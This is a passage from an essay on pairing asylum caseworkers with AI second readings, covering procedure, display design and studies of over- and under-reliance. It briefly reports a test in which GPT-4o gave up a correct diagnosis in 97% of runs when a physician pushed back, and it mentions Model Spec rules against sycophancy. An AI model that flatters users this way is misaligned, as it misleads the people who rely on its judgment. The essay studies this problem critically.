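An agency doesn't have to wait for that experiment before removing the officer's conclusion from the input, because this works under either explanation. Removing only her name might not be enough. If the text itself influences the output, a cover sheet with the note "inconsistent about date of arrest" could do as much harm as a message from the caseworker.

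### How forensic examiners handle the same problem

Forensic science has a precedent for this kind of separation. A fingerprint examiner who studies the suspect's print first may start to see its features in a smudged print from the crime scene. *Biased and Biasing* cites the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose fingerprint the FBI wrongly matched to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official investigation found that circular reasoning had contributed to the mistake. At least partly in response, the FBI's laboratory put more emphasis on a linear approach, in which examiners analyze the crime-scene print before they see the suspect's.

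Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner records the features of the trace evidence, such as the print from the crime scene, and how confident she is before she sees anything from a suspect. She then compares the trace with the suspect's print. She can still revise her analysis of the trace, but the procedure limits which changes she may make. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that she should document every change.

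*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the idea to expert decisions in general. Experts using LSU-E start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. For example, a detective would watch the camera footage before reading the eyewitness statements. *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, summarises a worksheet for applying the method.

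In a second reading, the transcript corresponds to the crime-scene print and the AI's conclusion to the suspect's print. Keeping the two separate is easier for officers in one way, because they can reach a finding without the AI, while a fingerprint examiner can't finish without the suspect's print.

But unlike the examiner, who didn't make the print, the caseworker helped to make the transcript. If she asked the applicant "Why did you say March last time?", her suspicion is part of the evidence, and deleting the question would remove the context for his answer. She can therefore withhold her conclusion from the AI, but not the doubts behind her questions. A second human reader of the transcript would have the same problem.

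### A procedure for officers

Put together, the evidence supports a procedure with four steps:

1. The officer studies the evidence and records her finding, the passages that support it and how sure she is. She may record that she can't tell. The software then locks this first reading.
2. The software sends the evidence to the model in a separate call, meaning a new request that carries over nothing from earlier conversations. It leaves out the officer's finding and notes.
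3. When both readings are complete, the software shows them to the officer together.
4. The officer records her final reading and gives a reason for any change, and the software keeps both earlier readings.

The software should enforce the separation, because people make mistakes. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, six of the 43 physicians in the AI-second group broke the instructions in at least one case. Some pasted in the wrong material, and some didn't start a new conversation for the next case.

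Caseworkers also need to word their questions to the model without revealing what they suspect. For example, they could ask "How many arrests does the applicant describe, and when?" rather than "Is the applicant's account of his arrest contradictory?" An agency could use standard questions like the first one for every claim.

The second reading should stay fixed once the officer has seen it. She may well want to ask the model which lines of the transcript support two arrests, and she can check those lines herself. But whether the model changes its answer when she argues tells her very little. In the tests by Lopez and colleagues, GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis in 97% of runs when the physician argued for a plausible wrong one. The versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning did so in only about 6% or 7% of runs, but they also accepted a valid correction only about a quarter of the time.

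The caseworker should see the second reading while she can still question the applicant. If she sees it a month later, she may have to choose between two readings of an incomplete transcript.

#### The cost in time

Recording a first reading takes some time, though perhaps not much. Physicians in the AI-second group spent an average of 688 seconds on each case, compared with 631 in the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the six physicians who deviated from the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was statistically significant. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference; both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray.

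Asylum files are much longer than these cases, so the percentages may not apply to them. But a caseworker already has to study the file and write a finding, and the model can process the same file meanwhile. The main extra work is comparing the two readings. Reading the AI's opinion first would save a lot of time only if it let officers skip some of the evidence.

#### The case for letting the AI go first

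The best argument for AI-first is that it did better on diagnoses and next steps in the trial by Everett and colleagues. An early suggestion might stop someone from settling on the wrong explanation, and it could prompt an officer to ask a question she would not have thought of.

But the trial didn't compare AI-first with the procedure above. The AI's input included the physician's own answers in the AI-second group but not in the AI-first group. Some of the AI-first advantage may therefore come from better AI output, which both groups would get if the AI produced its analysis in a separate call without those answers.

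Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) come closer to a fair comparison in *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*. Their system, PULSE, worked from the case alone. Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult hormone disorders by themselves, then revised their answers after seeing its output. Three other junior specialists and three residents (doctors still in training) had the output from the start. The first group ended with 48% to 56% of its main diagnoses right and the second with 45% to 62%, so neither order was clearly better. Residents gained the most. Those who had PULSE from the start were right at least 49% of the time, while residents without AI averaged 23%.

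Surprisingly, the specialists who diagnosed first ended up closer to the AI. Their final diagnoses correlated with PULSE's at 0.72 to 0.88, compared with 0.29 to 0.60 for the specialists who had its output throughout. Fogliato and colleagues had found the reverse. The groups in the newer study were tiny and contained different people, so individual habits could explain much of the difference between them. The junior specialists were also diagnosing very rare diseases, and may have had less faith in their first answers than Fogliato's radiologists, who had a median of nine years' experience.

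*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) similarly found that pathology experts gave the AI's advice almost as much weight as their own initial assessment, and more when they were short of time. Committing to a first reading doesn't stop the AI's reading from influencing an officer, but it gives her and her agency a record of what she thought beforehand, which showing her the AI's reading first can't provide.

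A better trial would add a group of physicians who answer first while the software withholds their answers from the model. Until someone runs that trial, officers should judge the evidence before seeing the AI's answer whenever their finding could deprive someone of protection or liberty. Consulting the AI first makes more sense when its output only shows where to look, as when an investigator has thousands of messages to search and will read the relevant ones herself.

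## Showing the officer where the two readings differ

Once the software has locked both readings, it has to show the officer where they differ. It could show only the AI's verdict, such as "two arrests", or add the passages behind it, a written explanation, a confidence figure or a case for the opposite answer. Most of these additions change how often people accept the AI's answer, regardless of whether it is right. A good display would lead officers to accept more correct readings without accepting more wrong ones, and very few displays have had this effect in experiments.

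### Evidence with and without a verdict

The most systematic comparison comes from Google DeepMind. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to judge whether sentences written by the Gemini model were accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about the claims and gave a verdict with a confidence score. One group worked without help, and nine others saw different parts of the assistant's output. Each group had about 70 people.

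The main results cover the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Its verdicts were right on about 60% of them, while unassisted workers were right on 69%. The table compares seven of the displays with working alone.

| What workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Search results and selected quotations | Helped (71.3% to 79.3%) | No clear effect (61.5% to 64.0%) |
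| Verdict | Helped | No clear effect |
| Verdict and confidence | Helped | Harmed |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Helped most (to 86%) | Harmed |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Helped (to 84%) | Harmed |
| Two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Only the quotations raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. Displays that combined reasoning with a verdict helped more when the assistant was right but misled people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotations may have been useful even when the verdict was wrong. An AI system can find the relevant lines but draw the wrong conclusion from them, and someone who sees only those lines can still reach the right one.

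An officer would probably gain less than the workers did, because they received web material they might never have found, while she has already read the transcript and selected passages can only redirect her attention. The assistant was also less accurate than the people it was helping. If an AI system were right far more often than the officers using it, the fuller displays might do more good than harm, because they would help in far more cases than they would mislead.

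By a later round, workers from the same pool had improved with practice, and their unaided accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75% to 83%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the difficult sentences, and the display with everything on it made people less accurate than working alone. Experienced officers may be more like these practised workers than like the beginners.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

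Quotations become riskier when they accompany a verdict. Chanda and colleagues studied this with a system called CORA. Their 46 physicians also supplied the reliance rates for the arithmetic of two readings. CORA retrieves passages from dermatology guidelines and a textbook, and a language model then picks an answer and lists the passages it used.

Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for 736 decisions in all. For each question, the physician first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages, rated whether each passage supported that answer, and kept or changed their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

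Some of that gain may have come from the physicians thinking again, because no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The published counts imply that CORA alone was right about 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored higher by always taking its answer.

How they responded to a disagreement depended heavily on what they thought of the citations:

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | Kept their answer when it was right and CORA's was wrong |
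|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. When no citation seemed to support the wrong answer, they did so in two of 25. The samples are very small. In the first group, physicians kept their correct answer in 34.8% of cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 53%.

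The figures are also only associations, because nobody assigned good or bad citations to the answers. The physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's conclusion, so a physician who already found the answer convincing may have rated the passage behind it more generously. Without a group that saw no citations, the study can't show how much the citations changed anyone's mind.

It was still reasonable for the physicians to pay attention to the citations. On questions where most of the physicians saw support in at least one citation, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% on the others. If anything, the physicians were too sceptical of answers without apparent support. In the 75 disagreements over such answers in the table, CORA was right 50 times, but the physicians ended up right only 40 times.

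The problem is passages that are on the right topic but don't establish the answer. Suppose the AI system cites the applicant's words "They let me go in October" as evidence of a second arrest. The line refers to the police and to October, but it would fit equally well if they had arrested him once, in March, and held him for seven months. A caseworker who checks only that the line exists and concerns the right events may not notice that it doesn't establish a second arrest.

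Making people look at each citation is therefore not enough. The physicians had to rate every passage before they could continue, and the software had highlighted the relevant sentences for them. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, but nobody asked them whether it supported their own answer just as well. An officer's display could include that second question, which might expose the problem with the line about October.

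### What people do when they can check the evidence

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) is a partial check on both studies. In the experiment, 208 online participants saw an AI system's verdict and certainty percentage for each of eight claims from fact-checking websites, and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third got no explanation. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

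They used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, and the type of explanation made no clear difference to either figure. The explanations may have added little because all three groups saw a verdict with a certainty figure, and in the DeepMind study that combination was enough to cause over-reliance by itself. This result may therefore be consistent with the DeepMind finding that reasoning shown with a verdict misleads people, although it seems to contradict it.

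The result fits better with what happened to the physicians. People who could easily read the evidence still used more than a third of the wrong verdicts. Every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show how many they would have used without it. Nobody gave an answer before seeing the AI's, so it also can't show who changed their mind.

The study by Warren and colleagues does give some practical guidance on layout. In earlier studies they cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In theirs, with the documents one click away on the same screen, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Among participants who had no explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. A caseworker should therefore see the actual lines of the transcript, and any explanation should be too short to replace them.

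Confidence figures influenced people even though they didn't indicate whether a verdict was right. The researchers had balanced the claims so that high certainty was no more common among right verdicts than wrong ones. Participants still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts, compared with 47% of the low-certainty ones.

### Showing two possible answers

An AI system that is unsure could give its two most likely answers instead of one. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), using questions about specialist knowledge, long documents, factual claims and deception. Before answering the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, participants saw its top two answers, each with a brief explanation.

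The questions were very hard. People working alone got 28.4% of them right, GPT-5-mini got 37.7%, and people who saw the two answers got 38.3%. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions where the model's preferred answer was right and by 5.3 points on the rest, though the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

When Xu and colleagues looked at individual responses, they found that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was right, which is when it should help most. The participants were lay people, and one of the researchers also led the DeepMind study, so the two studies aren't entirely independent. Still, the finding suggests that an officer may treat whichever answer comes first as the AI's real opinion and the other as an afterthought.

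Two complete arguments may also be too much to weigh. In the DeepMind study, opposing outputs protected workers from wrong verdicts but stopped them from benefiting from right ones. Jain and colleagues think the workers may have ignored the opposing outputs.

Another option is to break the question into smaller ones. Xu and colleagues had the model do this and passed the parts it was unsure of to people. The method helped on some tasks, such as looking up facts, but made no difference on the three that involved deception. The model's smaller questions were about the subject of each conversation, such as gardening advice, and none addressed whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. In the arrest case, questions about the police station and the length of detention would be just as unhelpful if none of them addressed whether the two dates refer to the same event.

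### Disagreement on purpose

A second reading differs from the officer's only when the AI system has reached a different conclusion. Some designers instead have the system produce an opposing view every time, hoping this will make people think harder.

A milder version adds another opinion to every case, whether or not it agrees with the AI's. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked people to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative while seeing an AI model's verdict. Some also saw a second opinion from another person. When it always appeared, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts but rejected more of its right ones, and their accuracy didn't improve. A further experiment found no clear difference when the researchers attributed the same opinions to another AI model.

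In the version where the second opinion agreed with the AI most often, over-reliance fell by about 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by about six. The AI was right on 75% of the reviews, so the 12-point fall applied only to the quarter of cases where it was wrong, while the six-point rise applied to the three-quarters where it was right. In every hundred reviews, people therefore gained about three right answers and lost between four and five. At those rates, a constant second opinion would increase the number of right answers only if the AI were right less than about two-thirds of the time.

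In a third experiment, participants could request the second opinion, but only about a third ever did. Over-reliance was 47% among 31 people who asked at least once and whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, compared with 61% among similar people who didn't have the option. Under-reliance didn't clearly rise. The result is promising, but the group was very small and the researchers selected it afterwards. Participants who asked for a second opinion also did so almost as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong.

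Making the second reading optional would therefore be risky, especially because confirmation bias can make a caseworker too sure of her finding to request one. The software should show her every real disagreement without being asked.

It should also show her more than that the two readings disagree. Lu and colleagues suspect that their participants treated disagreement as a sign that the AI was generally unreliable and didn't try to work out who was right about that particular review. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports something similar for panels of three AI systems. When the systems disagreed, people relied less on the majority, but their decisions weren't necessarily more accurate.

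#### A devil's advocate

A devil's advocate argues against whatever view a person holds. Language models can easily play this role, and they can be persuasive. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), a model argued against people's answers to two versions of the trolley problem, a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save several. In one version, 32% of participants reversed their judgment, and in the other 37% did.

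No group heard the counterarguments from a human, who may have been just as persuasive as the model. The dilemmas also have no agreed answers, so nobody can say whether the people who changed their minds judged better as a result. For an officer, this is the main objection to the design. An AI system that always argued against her would press her as hard on her correct findings as on her mistakes, and some applicants who really had described two arrests would lose a correct finding in their favour.

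#### Evidence for and against each answer

Miller's "evaluative AI", proposed in 2023, is a better model for a second reading. As *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) explains, the decision-maker picks a possible answer to examine, and the system gives the evidence for and against it without making a recommendation. Miller wanted to help people test their own hypotheses, which is close to what investigators already do.

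*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applied the idea to pictures of possible skin cancers. The tool lists features of the image that count for or against each diagnosis, using a measure called the weight of evidence. For a line in a transcript, the measure would be:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the line if there were two arrests ÷ probability of the line if there was one)

A positive value favours two arrests and a negative value favours one. "They let me go in October" would score close to zero if an applicant was about equally likely to say it in either case. Nobody has the data to calculate these probabilities for asylum interviews, so a number on the screen would have no sound basis. But a caseworker can make the same comparison without numbers. For each line, she can ask whether she would expect to read it if her interpretation were wrong.

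In *From Evidence to Decision* (2024), people who used this approach made better decisions than people who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. The researchers measured decision quality with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability someone gives and the actual outcome, and which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The approach took about as long as the usual recommendation and led to less over-reliance.

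This agrees with the DeepMind finding on quotations but seems at odds with the failure of the two opposing outputs. The form may matter, because readers have to choose between two complete arguments, whereas they can check lines one at a time when the lines are sorted by what they support.

A second reading can't fully follow Miller's proposal, because the AI system has to give an answer before anyone can compare it with the officer's. The display can still arrange the evidence as Miller proposes and include the lines that count against the AI's own reading.

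### How to word the disagreement

The officer first needs to know the exact point in dispute. "The readings differ on whether the applicant describes one arrest or two" gives her something to look for in the transcript. "The AI considers the applicant credible" would be worse, because it goes beyond the two dates and no single passage could confirm it.

The wording should also convey how much doubt there is. Warren and colleagues cite earlier work in which an opening such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. But the same phrase on every reading would soon lose its meaning, so the doubt has to be calibrated, meaning the AI should sound sure only as often as it turns out to be right. Saying what the doubt is about is even more useful. A caseworker who reads "Neither interviewer asked whether these were separate arrests" learns why the AI might be wrong and how she could find out.

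Officers are probably better off without a percentage for each reading. A percentage would look more precise, but an agency could justify it only by checking the AI's figures against cases with known answers, which asylum agencies rarely have. The check would show whether the figures were well calibrated, meaning that readings marked 70% were right about 70% of the time. On a similar task, the deception questions, Xu and colleagues found that the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Even the fairly well-calibrated scores in the DeepMind study contributed to over-reliance.

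*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) points out that an explanation can be readable and persuasive without matching how the model reached its answer. The display therefore shouldn't present a particular line as the AI's reason for choosing two arrests. It can describe the line as fitting two arrests better than one, a claim the officer can judge for herself.

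It may help to state what a reading assumes. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts that made people scrutinise plans and drafts written by AI. People prompted about assumptions judged more accurately whether the AI's work contained errors than people given a "what if" prompt, but they did not clearly do better than people given no prompt. This is weak support, but adding one line to the screen takes very little effort.

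#### What a model does by default

An agency that uses a commercial model also inherits the developer's choices about how the model should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists the headings of the 2025 version, which include rules against sycophancy and "overstepping" and guidelines to express uncertainty and state assumptions.

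All of these aims suit a second reading, but a model may fall short of them. OpenAI has built tests to measure how well its models follow the document, which the company continually revises, according to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). The headings also leave the details open. Expressing uncertainty could mean adding a vague disclaimer at the end or clearly stating which fact is missing, and only the second would help a caseworker. An agency should write its own instructions, requiring the model to state the point in dispute, the lines supporting each side and the missing information. It should then test them on the model version it plans to use, and again whenever the version changes.

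### A display for the two arrests

The display below applies these findings to the invented asylum case. The caseworker has recorded her reading, and the AI system has processed the transcripts without access to her reading.

| Part of the display | What the caseworker sees |
|---|---|
| Question | How many arrests does the applicant describe, and when? |
| Your reading | One arrest, which he dates to March in the first interview and October in the second. Fairly sure. |
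| AI reading | Probably two arrests, one in March and one in October. |
| Where they differ | Whether the March and October dates refer to the same arrest. |
| Fits two arrests better | First interview, line 212: "In March they took me from the shop." Second interview, line 88: "It was October when they came to my mother's house." |
| Fits one arrest better | First interview, lines 230–236: asked what else the police had done to him, he mentions no other arrest. |
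| Fits both | Second interview, line 97: "After they let me go, I knew I had to leave." |
| Assumption behind the AI reading | The shop and his mother's house are different places. |
| Missing information | Neither interviewer asked how many times police arrested him. |
| Question to ask | "How many times did the police arrest you?" |
| Final reading | One arrest / Two arrests / Can't tell yet. Reason for any change: |

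The software should copy the quoted lines directly from the transcript, using line numbers supplied by the model, so that the model can't misquote the applicant. A click should open the surrounding lines. Copying the lines guarantees only that he said the words. The model may still have put a line in the wrong row or left out one that matters, so the caseworker needs to be able to move lines and add her own.

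The AI reading includes the word "probably" because the evidence is mixed. The two places suggest separate arrests, but he didn't mention a second arrest in the first interview, which suggests there was only one. If he had said "the second time they arrested me", the AI could have left out "probably".

An agency might also try showing the display in two stages. The caseworker would first see the quoted lines in transcript order, without the AI's answer or its sorting, and mark each one as fitting one arrest, two arrests or both before seeing the rest of the display. Caseworkers would then judge the lines before knowing the AI's answer, whereas the physicians who used CORA already knew its answer when they rated its citations. Two stages would take longer, and the DeepMind study tested quotations without a verdict but not quotations followed by one. The agency should therefore compare the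 one-stage and two-stage displays on practice files before choosing.

"Can't tell yet" should be as prominent as the other two answers, because here it is the correct one until the applicant has answered the question. In the experiment on withholding judgment, AI advice almost eliminated people's willingness to say they didn't know. If the caseworker chooses "Can't tell yet", the software could add the question to her list for the next interview and leave the finding open.

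## When people defer wrongly and what reduces it

Even with a clear display, the officer has to decide which reading to believe. Under-reliance can be more common than over-reliance among professionals who commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice, though most warnings about AI advice concern over-reliance.

### Doctors who kept their own answers

*Calibrating Reliance* (Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, 2026) pools six simulation studies of AI second opinions, with more than 300 medical professionals in total. Participants read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or one of three kinds of endoscopy recording. They answered before and after seeing the AI's diagnosis, as in a second reading. The researchers simulated the AI, which was generally right about 80% of the time.

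When the AI contradicted them, participants switched to its answer in only 28% of cases. The share ranged from 13% for knee scans to 44% for spinal X-rays, where just seven specialists read 12 images each. The published odds ratios imply that people who were right kept their answer against a wrong AI more than 80% of the time, while people who were wrong accepted the AI's correction only a little over a third of the time. Cabitza and colleagues call following a wrong AI misuse and rejecting a correct one disuse, and conclude that disuse (under-reliance) was the bigger problem.

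When the AI is good, officers who rely on it too little lose much of its benefit. In the earlier arithmetic, which used reliance rates from dermatology, the accurate system raised an officer from 700 right answers to 793. With the rates implied here, she would get about 750.

The paper's abstract gives an average accuracy gain of 2 percentage points, but its results section gives 3.5. The text and main table also give different values for both kinds of mistake, though under-reliance is the larger problem in either version.

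Cabitza and colleagues also report that "appropriate reliance" was only 28%, which sounds worse than it is. Their measure divides the successes by all cases, including those where the doctor and the AI agreed from the start. If both were right, the case counts as a success only if the doctor became more confident, so a doctor who was already completely confident and stayed so lowers the score. The figure therefore doesn't show an agency what share of disagreements people handled well.

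### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, tested the opposite danger on 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

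Physicians who received the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their preferred diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 and 18 percentage points, respectively. These averages cover all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only in the three flawed cases, the gaps in those cases were about twice as large.

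Not all of this loss is over-reliance. The comparison group had error-free advice, and no group worked without AI. Some physicians who received a flawed recommendation might have made the same mistake without it, while physicians in the other group had help to avoid it.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant suggested diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 56% of consultations where they could see it and in 39% where they couldn't. Most of the shared mistakes would probably have happened even if the doctors hadn't seen the suggestion, and the 17-point difference could be due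 to chance.

The same assistant also raised the share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one, from 62% to 75%. The paper lists the assistant's manufacturer among its affiliations. If an agency counted every mistake an officer shared with the AI as over-reliance, it would blame the system for many errors it didn't cause.

People also over-rely on other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or a human expert. A second caseworker could mislead the first in much the same way.

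### Experience and confidence

The best-known evidence on how experience affects deference is a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, and gave them a suggested category for each. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
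|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study is now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers made up the suggestions and presented them as the output of a new AI product. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the 40 test mammograms, which Sánchez notes is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also apparently had no chance to record a first reading, which may be one reason they deferred so much more than the doctors in the studies by Cabitza and colleagues.

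Newer studies mostly find that experience helps people avoid deferring wrongly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those at the higher training level had 0.09 times the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level, though the researchers warn that the result needs confirmation because the sample was so small. A much larger dermatology study, summarised in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, found that medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced physicians did.

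Sources disagree about how expertise affects reliance on AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) cites reviews showing that automation bias affects highly experienced practitioners too. *Medical Economics* reports that highly trained experts, including physicians, have the strongest tendency to distrust and override algorithms.

These findings can all be true. Experts may follow wrong advice less often partly because they follow all advice less often. If so, experience would reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. Dratsch's figures don't support this, since the most experienced radiologists also did slightly better when the suggestion was right. But they might have rated those mammograms correctly without it. Researchers would have to record people's answers before showing them the advice, then measure how often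 people at each level of experience follow wrong advice and reject right advice, to settle the question.

I doubt that experience protects officers from wrongly deferring to an AI as well as it protects radiologists. Caseworkers don't get the feedback that radiologists get, so over 20 years a caseworker may become surer of her judgment without becoming more accurate.

People probably defer more when they are less confident, since they have more reason to take advice. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Von Felten and colleagues cite research showing that people who overestimate their abilities rely too little on AI, which suggests that less confident people rely on it more. Deferring when unsure is sensible if the answers people are unsure about are usually wrong. But a caseworker who is unsure only because she is new to the job may abandon a correct reading of the evidence after seeing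 a confident AI answer that contradicts it.

### Checking, time pressure and workload

People defer more when an answer is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of medical education. Sánchez's plausible explanation is that a doctor can look at a spot flagged during a colonoscopy, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

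The results he reviews fit this pattern. In one trial, software that flagged possible growths raised the share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. By contrast, access to GPT-4 barely improved diagnostic reasoning. The tasks differed in many other ways, so this remains a hypothesis, as Sánchez says.

If an AI system claims that line 88 of a transcript mentions October, a caseworker can check in seconds. If it claims that the applicant describes two arrests, she may have to reread both transcripts, and if it claims that his story is implausible, she may have no way to check. She has more chances to catch the system's mistakes when it makes only claims she can check quickly.

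Time pressure makes thorough checking less likely. In the experiments on hurried decisions described earlier, people gave AI advice more weight or challenged its mistakes less often, and van Zyl cites reviews that find more automation bias under time pressure. The evidence on workload is thinner. Sánchez notes that vigilance falls with fatigue and heavy caseloads, but this doesn't show how often tired people accept wrong advice.

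### Early success and fluent wording

Dratsch and colleagues made the system's first ten suggestions correct so that the radiologists would trust it. Every participant saw these ten suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the later mistakes. Von Felten and colleagues cite separate research in which good first impressions of an AI system increased over-reliance.

An agency could create the same problem by accident if it starts a pilot with simple files to avoid embarrassment. Its officers will learn that the system is nearly always right, and then get harder files on which it is wrong more often. Starting with files the system gets wrong could be just as bad, because officers might start ignoring its advice.

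Fluent wording has a clearer effect, at least on lay people. The dermatology study tested an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language, with nearly 800 participants ranging from lay people to primary care physicians. The explanations raised lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, such explanations improve lay people's overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time.

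Physicians' accuracy held steady even when wrong advice came with a convincing explanation. The lead author, quoted by Columbia DBMI, says an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, while for a less experienced person the explanation may become part of the evidence. This is worrying for asylum work because training can teach a physician what a melanoma generally looks like, but it can't tell a caseworker how many times police arrested a particular man. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were also experts, and they often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

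### Rare outcomes

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is when judging how likely it is in a particular case. Suppose 20 of 1,000 asylum applicants hand in a forged document, and an AI system flags 80% of forgeries and 10% of genuine documents. It will flag 16 forgeries and 98 genuine documents, so only 14% of its flags are right. A caseworker who knows that the system "catches 80% of forgeries" may treat each flag as about 80% likely to be right.

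In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, an AI system trained on too many dengue cases over-predicted the disease, which reinforced people's tendency to forget how rare it was. Such a system does more harm to people who already have this tendency. The balanced version of the system could help to correct that tendency.

The researchers also added an analysis of how answers changed over time, after noticing that repeated use of the AI could influence the answers people gave before seeing its advice. Locking an officer's first reading prevents the AI's reading of the current file from influencing it, but habits she picked up from the AI's readings of earlier files can still affect it. If an AI system tends to report contradictions, officers may slowly start to see more of them too, and the two readings would agree more often because the system had influenced the officers' judgment.

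When findings are rare, people are also tempted to feel reassured if the AI flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Their median detection rate for cancers the AI had missed fell from 71% without prompts to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had included an unusually large number of AI errors. A caseworker could make the same kind of mistake if she sees an empty "missing information" row on her display and concludes that there is nothing left to ask.

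### When the AI repeats the officer's mistake

False confirmation occurs when the AI agrees with an officer's mistake and makes her surer of it. This does harm even though her answer doesn't change. The measures of over-reliance and under-reliance don't capture it because they count only cases where the officer and the AI disagree.

*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) looked for false confirmation among 28 pathology experts, most with at least ten years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with estimates from a real AI model. For cases where the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction, the researchers tested whether experts gave the AI more weight when its estimate was close to their own. According to *What's the Difference?*, the AI's agreement reinforced the experts' mistakes.

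*What's the Difference?* measured how agreement affects confidence. Its 81 lay participants chose a diagnosis for each of eight short cases, then heard a recorded AI recommendation. The researchers had decided in advance whether it would confirm or contradict whatever the participant chose, so agreement carried no information about whether the diagnosis was right. Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials where the AI contradicted them and 1.2% of those where it agreed. Their confidence still rose after agreement, and it barely moved after contradiction.

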